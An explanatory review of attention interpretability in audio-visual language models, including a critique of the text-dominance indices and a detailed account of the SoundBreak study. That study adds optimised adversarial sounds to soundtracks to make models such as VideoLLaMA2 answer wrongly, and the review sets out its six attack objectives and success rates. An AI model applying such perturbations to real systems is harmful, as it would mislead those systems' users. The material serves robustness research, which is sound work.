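# How attention shifts between audio, video and text in multimodal language models under attack or conflicting input

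## How these models combine sound, video and text, and what attention weights measure

An audio-visual language model takes in sound, video and text and answers in text. A user can give it a clip of a street and ask what is making the noise. Examples are VideoLLaMA2 and the Omni models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each converts its whole input into a single sequence of tokens, which represent small parts of the input such as a piece of a word, a patch of a video frame or a slice of sound.

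Researchers want to know whether a model's answer depended on the audio, the video or the text. This is hard to tell from an ordinary clip because the sound and picture agree. A model that reports barking may have processed the bark, or only the image of the dog. Researchers therefore alter one input, or make two inputs conflict, and see what changes. Many also examine the model's attention weights, which set how much each position in the network's input draws on every other. These weights are convenient to use because the model already computes them and they can be read as percentages. They are meant to be evidence of reliance, which is how much the answer changes when someone alters or blocks an input. Whether a shift in attention shows a shift in reliance is a separate question, and it is hard to answer largely because of how the weights are produced.

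### From a clip to one sequence

Separate networks, called encoders, process sound and pictures first. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni resamples the soundtrack to 16 kHz and turns it into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. Its audio encoder then produces one vector (a list of numbers) for roughly every 40 milliseconds. The vision encoder cuts each frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. A small learned module, called an adapter or projector, converts each encoder's output into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes sound, image and word vectors in the same way.

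The number of tokens varies widely between inputs. Ten seconds of sound becomes about 250 tokens, at 40 milliseconds per token. A single 448-by-448-pixel image becomes 256 tokens, and a short question becomes perhaps twenty.

The input usually starts with a system prompt containing standing instructions, followed by the clip and then the user's question (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, *From Senses to Decisions*, 2026). Within the clip, some models interleave sound and picture by time. Qwen2.5-Omni cuts the clip into two-second chunks and places each chunk's video tokens before its audio tokens, a layout that *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) writes as [V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂, …]. Its successor, Qwen3-Omni, drops the fixed chunks and aligns the two streams through position numbers that follow absolute time (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen3.5-Omni adds a timestamp, written as text,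 before each time step of the video (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026), so anyone who measures attention to "text" in that model has to decide whether to count the timestamps as text. VideoLLaMA2 uses a simpler method, which Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoundBreak* as concatenating the audio vectors with the visual tokens.

### Attention scores and attention weights

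The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers, 28 of them in VideoLLaMA2. Within a layer, attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. For every position the layer computes three vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Comparing the query of position *i* with the key of position *j* gives the attention score *s*, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights α:

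$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+M_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}+M_{im})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors and *M* is the causal mask, which equals 0 where *j* is at or before *i* and minus infinity where *j* comes later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, no position can attend to anything that comes after it. The opening video tokens of a clip therefore cannot attend to the soundtrack, while the question, at the end, can attend to everything before it. The output *o* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. After the last layer, the model uses the final position to compute a raw score, called an output logit, for every candidate next word. Output logits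 are different from attention scores, although some papers call both "logits".

The attention weights from any one position sum to 1. Suppose a position can read only three tokens: a text token with a score of 2, and a video token and an audio token with scores of 1 each.

| | Text | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 2, 1 and 1 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Audio score raised to 3 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
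| Original scores, but ten video tokens instead of one | 19.8% | 72.9% | 7.3% |

Raising the audio score cuts the weight on video by more than half, even though the video score stays the same, because softmax weights must sum to 1. A paper that reports both a rise in attention to audio and a fall in attention to video may therefore be describing a single change. A better check is the ratio between the weights of the two modalities whose scores did not change. Here, text has 2.72 times the weight of video both before and after the change. If video had also lost weight relative to text, something other than the softmax would have to explain it.

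### The choices behind an attention figure

A statement such as "video receives 30% of the attention" depends on several choices about how to measure attention, so two papers that choose differently can report different results for the same model.

- **Scores or weights.** Scores have no fixed total. Add 5 to all three scores in the example and every weight stays as it was, so a rise in raw audio scores may mean nothing. Papers do not always keep the two apart. Hussain and colleagues define their measure on attention logits in the main text and on attention weights in the appendix.
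- **Which positions do the reading.** Every position has its own set of weights. Hussain and colleagues add up the attention from all positions, so video tokens reading other video tokens count as well. The causal mask also tilts such a sum towards tokens early in the sequence, because more positions come after them. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, average over the words that the model generates in a caption. Suharitdamrong and colleagues take only the last position, where the model forms a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question.
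- **Which layers and heads go into the average.** An average of 10% over 30 layers can mean 10% in each, or 50% in six of them and nothing in the rest. Averaging over heads hides specialised heads in the same way.
- **Token count.** The attention share of a modality is the fraction of weight that goes to all its tokens together. Per-token attention divides by their number. In the last row of the table, video has a share of 72.9% and a per-token attention of 7.3%, exactly the same as audio. Both figures are correct, and they invite opposite conclusions.

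### Why weight need not equal importance

Even with all these choices stated, an attention figure measures only the weight one position gives another. The layer multiplies that weight by a vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured this in BERT, an earlier text-only model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT puts very large weights on separator tokens, which mark where a paragraph ends. The rank correlation between weight and vector length for these tokens was −0.69, meaning that their vectors tended to be short where the weights were large, and the product of the two was small. Among ordinary words the correlation was close to zero, at −0.06. The weights are therefore much less reliable for some kinds of token than others, and no single correction factor can fix them.

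A related problem is the attention sink, a token that draws much attention because of its unusually large activations (the numbers in its internal vector) rather than its content. In text models, the first token and punctuation marks are often sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found sinks among image patches too. The same few patches drew high weights whichever word the model was processing. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) adds that these patches often show background.

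The number of sinks in a model depends on the definition. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if its value in one of a few fixed dimensions is at least 20 times the root mean square of its whole vector, and they found that removing the visual sinks barely affected the answers. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, applied that threshold to Qwen2.5-Omni and found that it labelled most tokens in the deeper layers as sinks, including patches that showed the object in the question. They preferred an older criterion from text models, under which an activation must be greater than 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median. That usually leaves one dominant sink per layer. They also found that suppressing the sink pattern lowered accuracy, because a sink's value vector acts as a shared constant in the output of nearly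 every position. Attention weight on a sink can therefore affect the computation without being evidence that the model used the picture.

Each layer adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, so deeper in the network the labels "audio", "video" and "text" describe where a vector started and no longer what it contains. Suharitdamrong and colleagues traced audio and video content in Qwen2.5-Omni into the tokens of the question, and from there to the last position. A last position that puts nearly all its weight on the question may therefore be receiving audio and video information indirectly, even though all of that weight is counted as attention to text. This seems to me the most awkward of the three problems for comparing modalities, since no adjustment to the weights of a single layer can correct it.

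### The dispute of 2019

Researchers were debating what attention weights measure well before audio-visual language models existed. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly tested recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with an attention step added on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction. They found only weak agreement between the measures, and different weights often produced the same prediction. For one hostile film review, they built an alternative set of weights that moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted score stayed at 0.01.

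Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this procedure detached the weights from the trained parts of the model that compute them, and did so afresh for each example. They also held that a second possible explanation does not make the original one false: attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". They proposed four tests:

- replace the learned weights with uniform ones and see whether performance drops;
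- retrain with other random seeds, to learn how much the weights vary anyway;
- use the weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation;
- train a complete rival model that matches the predictions with different attention.

The results were mixed. On two news datasets, uniform weights did about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights mattered little there. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, the simpler model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.753 when guided by the learned weights, 0.503 with the rival model's weights and 0.404 with uniform weights. The learned weights had therefore captured useful information, but some rival models made nearly the same predictions with quite different attention weights.

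Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation wanted, plausible or faithful. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews later work, including the view that this depends heavily on the language task. Claims that a model relied on a particular input, such as the soundtrack, need a faithful explanation because they are about what produced the model's output.

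### Attention knockout

A more direct test is attention knockout, which prevents chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions in some layers and measures how the output changes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it for text models in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In the formula above, they set the mask *M* to minus infinity for the chosen pairs, in every head, over a window of neighbouring layers. In sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the model's original completion by up to 60%.

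Suharitdamrong and colleagues apply the same method to audio and video tokens and report the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

$$\Delta p=\frac{p_{\text{knockout}}-p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

If blocking the audio lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, the relative change is −0.75, so the blocked route mattered. A value near zero means that blocking the route had little effect.

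The model may still need the sound even if blocking attention to it barely changes the output. Audio content may have moved into the question's tokens in layers before the block starts. Or the picture may supply the same answer, in which case blocking either input alone changes little. Knockout also changes the attention to the remaining tokens, because the softmax redistributes the freed weight among them. In the worked example, blocking the audio token raises the weight on text to 73.1% and on video to 26.9%. Still, knockout measures an effect on the output, which attention weights alone do not.

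### Three kinds of adversarial pressure

The experiments put models under pressure in quite different ways, and the same shift in attention can mean different things in each.

An optimised perturbation is a signal that an attacker adjusts step by step to make the model fail, then adds to an input. Hussain and colleagues perturb only the soundtrack. The signal need not mean anything to a human listener, and computing it usually requires access to the model's internals. The attacker can also optimise the signal to change attention itself. If it was optimised to raise attention to audio, that rise is expected, and only its size and its link to wrong answers are findings.

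Misleading speech or text affects a model through its meaning. For example, someone without access to the model can take a clip of a dog and add a voice-over calling it a cat, or print the false label across the frame. A model has to process a false statement before it can discount it, so attention to the added words is not in itself a fault.

A conflict clip is a video whose sound and picture show different events. Researchers usually make one by swapping in the audio from another video. Selvakumar and colleagues did this with clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human descriptions of their sounds, and asked the model to describe what it sees and hears. The sound and the picture may both be accurate records of real events, so a good answer reports both. Discounting the audio is an error in this task, although it is the right response to a voice-over that makes false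 statements.

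## Correcting for token count: the study of text dominance

A short video can add more than two thousand tokens to an input whose question has only fifteen, so video can receive half of the attention even when a typical video token receives almost none. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *When Language Overrules* by dividing attention by token count. They posted the study in August 2025 and revised it in November 2026. They tested models on ordinary benchmark questions about images, video, audio, time series and graphs, with no attack and no conflict between sound and picture. With one main exception, a text token drew more attention on average than a token of the other modality, which they call text dominance. In the abstract, they go further and claim that models "depend heavily on text" and underuse everything else. The attention figures alone do not establish this, and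 some of the study's own experiments are evidence against it.

### The two indices

Let A_T be the total attention to text tokens and A_O the total attention to all other tokens. |T| and |O| are the numbers of tokens in the two groups.

$$\text{MDI}=\frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|},\qquad \text{AEI}=\frac{A_T/(A_T+A_O)}{|T|/(|T|+|O|)}$$

The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is the per-token attention to text divided by the per-token attention to everything else. The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) is text's share of the attention divided by its share of the tokens. Both equal 1 when text gets attention in proportion to its token count, and both are higher when it gets more than that.

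Take an input with 40 text tokens, 100 audio tokens and 800 video tokens:

| | Tokens | Attention share | Per-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 | 50% | 1.25% |
| Audio | 100 | 10% | 0.10% |
| Video | 800 | 40% | 0.05% |

Video gets four times as much attention as audio in total but half as much per token. The 40 text tokens get 50% of the attention, or 1.25% each, and the 900 audio and video tokens share the other 50%, or about 0.0556% each. The MDI is the ratio of these two per-token averages, 1.25 / 0.0556, or about 22.5. The AEI for text is its share of attention (50%) divided by its share of the 940 tokens (about 4.26%), or 11.75.

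The AEI has a ceiling, here 23.5, because text can receive at most 100% of the attention. The MDI has no ceiling and climbs steeply as the attention to other tokens approaches zero. For any one input, though, the token counts are fixed, so both indices depend only on text's attention share and rise and fall together. A high AEI is therefore not independent evidence of text dominance when the MDI is also high.

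Both indices also pool audio with video. If audio had 40% of the attention in the example and video 10%, the MDI would still be 22.5, so neither index can show whether a model has shifted its attention from audio to video.

### Results by depth

Wu and colleagues average the MDI over the first two, middle two and last two layers of each model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, it rises from 1.58 in the early layers to 10.23 in the middle layers and 17.37 in the late ones. In VideoLLaMA3-7B, it reaches 157.53 in the late layers. In Qwen2-Audio-7B, it falls from 3.24 in the middle layers to 1.16 in the late ones, which is close to an even balance.

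Video still gets 50.9% of VideoLLaMA3's attention in those same layers, so the earlier figure doesn't mean that the model almost ignores the video. Both numbers are possible because the input has 15 text tokens and 2,339 video tokens, so each text token gets about 3.3% of the attention and each video token about 0.02%.

Total attention seems a better starting point than per-token attention for judging how much a modality could contribute to the output, because a layer's output is a weighted sum over all tokens. In VideoLLaMA3's late layers, about half of that weight falls on video. Per-token attention measures how much weight the layer gives an average token, which is useful for deciding which tokens to drop. However, an MDI of 157.53 does not mean that text influenced the answer 157 times as much as video.

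High attention to text doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses what the text says, either. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier measured per-token attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B and also called it "attention efficiency". After the second layer, a system prompt token received 472 times as much attention as an image token, and the system prompt as a whole received 85% of the total. The system prompt has almost no bearing on the question, so much of this attention probably goes to attention sinks.

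The figure of 472 is also far above the 17.37 that Wu and colleagues report for the same model. Chen and colleagues looked only at the system prompt, measured attention from the words of the answer, and averaged over 30 layers instead of two. Total attention also varies between studies. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, report that attention from text to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 falls with depth from 0.68 to about 0.04, whereas *When Language Overrules* puts the image's share in late layers at 28%.

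Wu and colleagues attribute text dominance to three things: redundant tokens in the other modalities, the way a model connects its encoders to its language model, and tasks whose wording carries essential information. Their evidence for the second is that the MDI reaches 33.1 in Qwen2.5-VL, which has a more elaborate connection than LLaVA-1.5. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their training, and the study lists such comparisons among its limitations. *MaLoRA* (2025) proposes a different cause, which is that the keys of image tokens lie outside the region where text keys lie, and this mismatch shifts attention towards text. If so, part of the imbalance comes from the geometry of the vectors, regardless of what the image shows.

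### Repeating the same audio

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of token count directly by repeating an input's non-text tokens five or ten times, which adds length but no information. In Qwen2-Audio, the MDI rose from 1.16 to 6.73 with five copies and to 8.70 with ten.

The softmax alone cannot explain this rise, because the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on their scores. If each copy had the same attention score as the original, the per-token ratio between text and audio would not change at all. A second possibility is that audio keeps roughly the same total attention however many copies there are. The index would then grow in proportion to the number of copies:

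| Copies of the audio | MDI if scores stay the same | MDI if audio's total attention stays the same | MDI measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.80 | 6.73 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 11.60 | 8.70 |

The measurements are much closer to the second pattern. The split of total attention between text and audio shifted only modestly, slightly towards text with five copies and somewhat towards audio with ten. Most of the sevenfold rise in the index comes from dividing audio's attention by a larger number of tokens. The middle layers fit this pattern less well. Their MDI rose from 3.24 to 10.10 with ten copies, so audio's total attention there must have grown considerably.

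GraphGPT, a model that answers questions about networks of linked items, was the study's main exception to text dominance, with an MDI of 0.20. When the researchers repeated the graph tokens, the MDI rose to 1.35. By this measure, the model switched from favouring the graph to favouring text, although the input still contained the same graph.

Wu and colleagues conclude that modality dominance depends on the structure of the input and is not a fixed trait of the model. The data support this, but that dependence also makes the index a poor sign of reliance, since its value can rise sevenfold while the information available stays the same. They do not report accuracy for the repeated inputs, so we don't know whether the answers changed too. The model may also have processed ten copies of a recording differently because such input is unusual, and they acknowledge that repetition may have such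 side effects.

A comparison with natural inputs avoids that problem. Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, gave Qwen3-Omni-30B the same 40 reading-comprehension passages as speech, as text and as an image of a printed page, each time with the same question. The model got 32 answers right from speech, 33 from text and 31 from the page. Yet at layer 2 a text token received 9.2 times as much attention as an audio token. Part of the gap arises because the same words took up 1,170 tokens as speech but only 318 as text. The rest arises because text also received more attention in total, 25.9% compared with 10.2% for speech.

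So a large per-token gap can exist even when the model shows no visible difference in how well it uses speech and text. But the test never made the two compete, so it does not show which one the model would follow if they disagreed.

Image resolution creates the same difficulty. He, Liao and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Curse*, argue that per-token measures spuriously show extreme text dominance when images have higher resolution. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on images from 112 by 112 to 896 by 896 pixels. At one token per 28-by-28-pixel square, these images range from 16 to 1,024 tokens. If the total attention to an image stayed constant, attention per token would therefore be 64 times lower at the highest resolution than at the lowest. Their alternative measure compares attention within groups of inputs that have similar token counts, and gives more weight to the layers that contribute to correct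 answers. Other researchers have adopted the original indices. *Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports higher AEI values as a sign that its method balances the modalities.

### Removing the images

Wu and colleagues warn that their indices are not causal, but one of their tests does measure reliance on the image, by removing it. They sorted questions for LLaVA-1.5 by MDI and compared accuracy with and without the image. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest MDI, where attention favoured text most, and raised it from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest. If a high index meant that the model was answering from the text, the highest-MDI group should have been harmed least.

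They interpret the imbalance as a fault. They think the model gives images too little attention in the cases where images matter, and that it would do better if it attended to them more.

Low average attention to an image could instead mean that a few image tokens are enough. A question about the colour of a car may need only four of 576 patches. A model that attended only to those four would have low average attention across the patches, but its answer would still depend entirely on the image.

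The test cannot distinguish between the two. Both are also weakened by the low-index group's starting accuracy of 15%, which left little to lose. The model may have failed to use those images in the first place, perhaps because the questions were too hard. The study gives no error bars, and the rise from 15% to 20% could be noise.

### Whether a few image tokens are enough

If a few tokens suffice, discarding most of the others should barely lower accuracy, and Wu and colleagues' own results support this. On 500 multiple-choice questions about images, accuracy was 73.4% with every image token, 73.6% after they removed the three quarters they judged least informative, and 72.6% after they removed nine tenths. Removing three quarters at random lowered accuracy to 70.6%, so it matters which tokens remain.

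The study presents this kind of compression as a way to rebalance attention. Removing 90% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens lowers the late-layer MDI from 17.37 to 1.84. But the index would have fallen to 1.74 if the image had kept the same total attention with a tenth of the tokens. The model was probably giving the image about as much attention as before, spread over fewer tokens.

A test on 2,000 video questions shows more clearly that the index can move closer to balance whether accuracy rises or falls. With the whole video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 61% correctly and had an MDI of 523.83. Keeping only the half of the video tokens that received the most attention raised accuracy to 64% and lowered the index to 271.68. Keeping a random half also lowered the index, to 313.70, but accuracy fell to 58%.

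In the same result, the most attended video tokens were more useful than random ones, so attention weights did help with the narrower task of ranking tokens within a modality. *What's in the Image?* (2024) likewise found that a vision-language model lost little performance when it kept only its most attended image tokens and worked from a context 15 times smaller. But this ranking becomes less reliable in deeper layers. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that by the 14th layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, choosing tokens at random preserved more useful information than any of the selection methods tested, including several based on attention.

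Many image tokens carry little useful information. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, estimate that about 40% are either sinks or "dead" tokens, which are nearly the same for every image and draw minimal attention. Removing the sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B left its average benchmark score almost unchanged, at 52.8 against 52.7. A per-token average gives all these tokens the same weight as any other, so the dead ones lower it without showing how the model treats informative patches.

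A further problem is that LLaVA-1.5-7B's MDI of 17.37 comes from the last two of its 32 layers, when the model no longer needs direct access to the image tokens on some tasks. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* reports that all the image tokens can be removed at layer 16 with little loss on MME, a general test of visual questions, and at layer 24 with little loss on TextVQA, which requires reading words in the image. *HiDrop* (2026) also finds almost no loss when they are removed after layer 24, but performance collapses if they are removed in the shallow or middle layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier layers have already gathered the relevant image content into a few non-image tokens. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found something similar with the question's tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni.

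This favours the rival reading for LLaVA-1.5 on questions with short answers, but it does not rule out under-attention in other models or tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses image tokens until about layer 20 for general questions and about layer 27 for reading text in images. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) finds that models can lose the image tokens early and still produce a one-token answer reasonably well, while longer outputs need them in deeper layers because the model uses the image again as it writes. Low attention to the image in the late layers is therefore more worrying when a model is writing a caption than when it is choosing between A and B.

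## An attack on the soundtrack alone: design and conditions

Unlike the study of text dominance, *SoundBreak* involves an attack. Hussain and colleagues add a sound to a clip's audio, leave the picture and the question unchanged, and count how many correct answers become wrong. They design some of these sounds to shift the model's attention, so their results bear on whether a shift in attention also changes answers.

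In a preprint posted in January 2026, Hussain and colleagues covered three models and added the sounds digitally. For the final version, which appeared in July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, they added a fourth model and simulated room acoustics.

### One sound for every clip

The attacker computes a single ten-second sound and adds it to every clip, repeating it where the soundtrack is longer. Because the same sound has to work on thousands of clips, it must exploit something they have in common. The attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts as a success.

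It is also a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change in the sound would affect any quantity inside the model. Hussain and colleagues nevertheless call the threat realistic, because an attacker might control only a microphone, a nearby loudspeaker or a transmission channel. That attacker would still need a copy of the model, or a sound that also works on models it was not computed for.

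The preprint lists playback in a real room as an open problem. For the final version, Hussain and colleagues modelled room impulse responses, which describe how a room echoes a short click, and found that the perturbations remained effective. This accounts for echoes, but a real loudspeaker and microphone would also distort the sound.

### Six objectives for six points in the model

An objective is a number that the attacker lowers by adjusting the sound. Hussain and colleagues use six objectives, each of which measures a different stage of the model's processing, from soundtrack to answer.

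The encoder objective lowers the cosine similarity between the vectors that the language model receives for the clean sound and those it receives for the perturbed sound. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For this objective, the attacker needs only the audio encoder and the projector that follows it, without any questions or answers.

Two objectives act on the total attention to video and to audio:

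$$S_m=\sum_{l,\,h,\,i}\;\sum_{j\in T_m}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij},\qquad m\in\{v,a\}$$

Here *m* stands for video (*v*) or audio (*a*), α is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j* in layer *l* and head *h*, and T_m is the set of that modality's token positions. One attack minimises S_v to suppress attention to video, and the other minimises −S_a to amplify attention to audio.

Both sums run over all *L* layers, all *H* heads in each layer and all *N* reading positions. The model forms its answer at the last position, which is only one of the *N*, so an attack can raise S_a a great deal through positions that have little to do with the answer. Because of the causal mask, the attack cannot change the attention weights of tokens that come before the audio.

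Since the weights from each position sum to 1, the attention to video, audio and text has a fixed total:

$$S_v+S_a+S_{\text{text}}=L\cdot H\cdot N$$

An attack can therefore increase attention to audio by shifting it from text, without reducing attention to video. It can also reduce attention to video by shifting it to text. The total is fixed only in the appendix's version of the sums, because the main text's version uses raw scores.

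Another objective randomises attention. At each step, the attacker draws a random attention pattern and moves the model's pattern towards it. Because the random pattern changes every time, an even spread over all readable positions fits best on average. The objective therefore pushes each modality's share of attention towards its share of the tokens.

The hidden-state objective lowers the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for clean sound and those for perturbed sound, averaged over every layer and position. The answer-likelihood objective lowers the probability of the correct answer and does not require assuming which part of the model will fail.

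The combined attack adds up all six terms with equal weights, but this doesn't give them equal influence. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, while the attention weights in a model with 28 layers and an input of 1,000 positions add up to 28,000 times the number of heads per layer. The attention terms may therefore dominate the sum. The preprint does not report results with any of the terms left out, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

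Every perturbation enters through the audio encoder and can change attention only by changing the audio vectors. If the model then answers wrongly, the cause may be the altered content of those vectors rather than the extra attention they receive. An objective's success therefore does not by itself show that the component it targets is a weak point.

### Models, question sets and the success measure

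In the preprint, Hussain and colleagues mainly attack VideoLLaMA2, the only model on which they use all six objectives. They attack Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni with two objectives, answer likelihood and encoder output, and also use these models to test whether a sound computed for one model works on another.

The three question sets differ in both their sounds and their answers:

- AVQA has multiple-choice questions about some 57,000 short videos of everyday scenes.
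- Music-AVQA asks for short answers about musical performances, such as which instruments are playing.
- AVSD uses more than 11,000 videos of people doing ordinary things at home. The model writes a description, and a second language model judges it correct or incorrect.

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{correct with clean sound and wrong with perturbed sound}}{\text{correct with clean sound}}$$

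The figure excludes questions that the model already got wrong, so those errors cannot inflate it. With clean sound, VideoLLaMA2 correctly answered 95.6% of the AVQA questions and 80.7% of the Music-AVQA questions. The Music-AVQA result is close to the 80.9% that *VideoLLaMA 2* (2024) reports for version 2.1 of the model.

The success rate doesn't count answers that change from wrong to right. On Music-AVQA, the combined attack, trained on AVQA, had a success rate of 13.80%. Out of 100 questions, that would turn about 11 of the 81 originally correct answers wrong and lower accuracy to about 70%. Accuracy fell only to 75.0%, so about five wrong answers must have become right. Much of the attack's effect on this set seems to be answers changing in both directions.

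### How success depends on the question set

The attack works well only on the kind of clip it was trained on. The rates below are all for VideoLLaMA2.

| Training set | Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVQA | Combined | 96.03% | 13.80% | 59.48% |
| AVQA | Encoder output | 89.12% | 12.92% | 57.03% |
| Music-AVQA | Encoder output | 2.30% | 89.07% | 24.55% |

A sound trained on Music-AVQA reaches 89.07% on that dataset, so Music-AVQA is not inherently harder to attack. The same sound has almost no effect on AVQA. What these perturbations exploit seems to depend on the other audio in the clip, the form of the question, or both.

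Hussain and colleagues say that the AVQA attacks transfer reasonably well to AVSD, but the AVSD figures are hard to interpret. Every AVQA-trained attack scored at least 41% on AVSD, even those that had little effect on AVQA itself. One sound trained on Music-AVQA flipped 2.20% of answers on AVQA and 21.93% on AVSD. A free description can change in many small ways, any of which may alter the judge's verdict. Without knowing how often a harmless added sound changes the verdict, we cannot tell how much of the 59.48% is due to the attack.

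### How success depends on the model

To test transfer between models, Hussain and colleagues computed answer-likelihood perturbations on each of the three models and tried them on all three:

| Computed on | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27% | 4.61% | 3.62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.97% | 5.10% | 1.12% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.80% | 3.80% | 4.40% |

No perturbation reaches 5% on any model other than the one it was made for. The paper concludes that the attacks exploit features of a particular model rather than a weakness all such models share.

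That may well be true, but this is a poor test of it, because the perturbations barely worked even on the models they were trained on. The transfer test used a version that reached only 10.27%. With longer training on more clips, the same objective reached 93.15% on VideoLLaMA2, and the test doesn't show whether that stronger version would transfer.

The preprint's abstract describes severe failures "across three state-of-the-art models", but all the high success rates in the table for these question sets are for VideoLLaMA2. The encoder attack was also weaker on the Qwen models. It lowered the cosine similarity to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder, but only to 0.74 on Qwen2.5-Omni's and 0.93 on Qwen3-Omni's, even when the attacker computed the sound using the encoder under attack.

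### How loud the added sound is

Both versions of the abstract state that attacks can succeed at low perceptual distortion, and they give two thresholds. One is a score of at most 0.08 on LPIPS, a measure built for images, which Hussain and colleagues apply to spectrograms. Lower scores mean that the two spectrograms look more alike to an image-recognition network. The other is a scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0 decibels:

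$$\text{SI-SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{energy of the original sound}}{\text{energy of the added sound}}$$

At 0 decibels the added sound carries as much energy as the original, so this is a generous definition of low distortion, and several of the attacks don't meet it. The third column below expresses each ratio as the energy of the added sound relative to the original. The last column shows how well each attack worked against Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recordings of people reading aloud.

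| Objective | SI-SNR (dB) | Relative energy | LPIPS | Success on Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | −11.48 | 14.1 | 0.22 | 98.20% |
| Encoder output | −1.77 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 97.38% |
| Video attention suppressed | −1.02 | 1.3 | 0.07 | 17.99% |
| Audio attention amplified | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 9.25% |
| Attention randomised | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 11.29% |
| Hidden states | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 7.37% |
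| Combined | −6.23 | 4.2 | 0.14 | 66.88% |

The combined attack has a 96.03% success rate on AVQA, but it adds about four times the energy of the original soundtrack and misses both thresholds. Audio amplification is the most successful on AVQA of the three attacks that meet both thresholds, at 56.21%. No attack in the preprint therefore has both the 96% success rate and the low distortion mentioned in the abstract.

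Other work on audio attacks uses much stricter limits. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, require a ratio of 20 decibels, which means the original speech has 100 times the energy of the added sound. Within that limit, they raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%.

Limits on amplitude differ just as widely. On a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, Hussain and colleagues cap the perturbation at between 0.3 and 1.0, depending on the experiment. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) caps it at 0.02. Xie and colleagues point out that amplitude is a crude guide to what people notice, because the ear responds more to energy than to the size of single samples. Only tests with listeners could settle whether the sounds are inconspicuous, and the preprint used no human annotators.

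The Whisper results also cast doubt on the preprint's conclusion that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of the distortion. The encoder and video-suppression perturbations are about equally loud, but one defeats Whisper on nearly every recording and the other on fewer than a fifth. The combined perturbation has almost three times the energy of the encoder perturbation but does less damage, so the content of the sound evidently matters too.

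### The missing control

A loud noise played over a clip may make a model give wrong answers simply because it hides the original sound. To show that optimisation caused the failures, an experiment must compare the attack with an unoptimised sound of equal loudness. Hussain and colleagues report no such comparison in the preprint.

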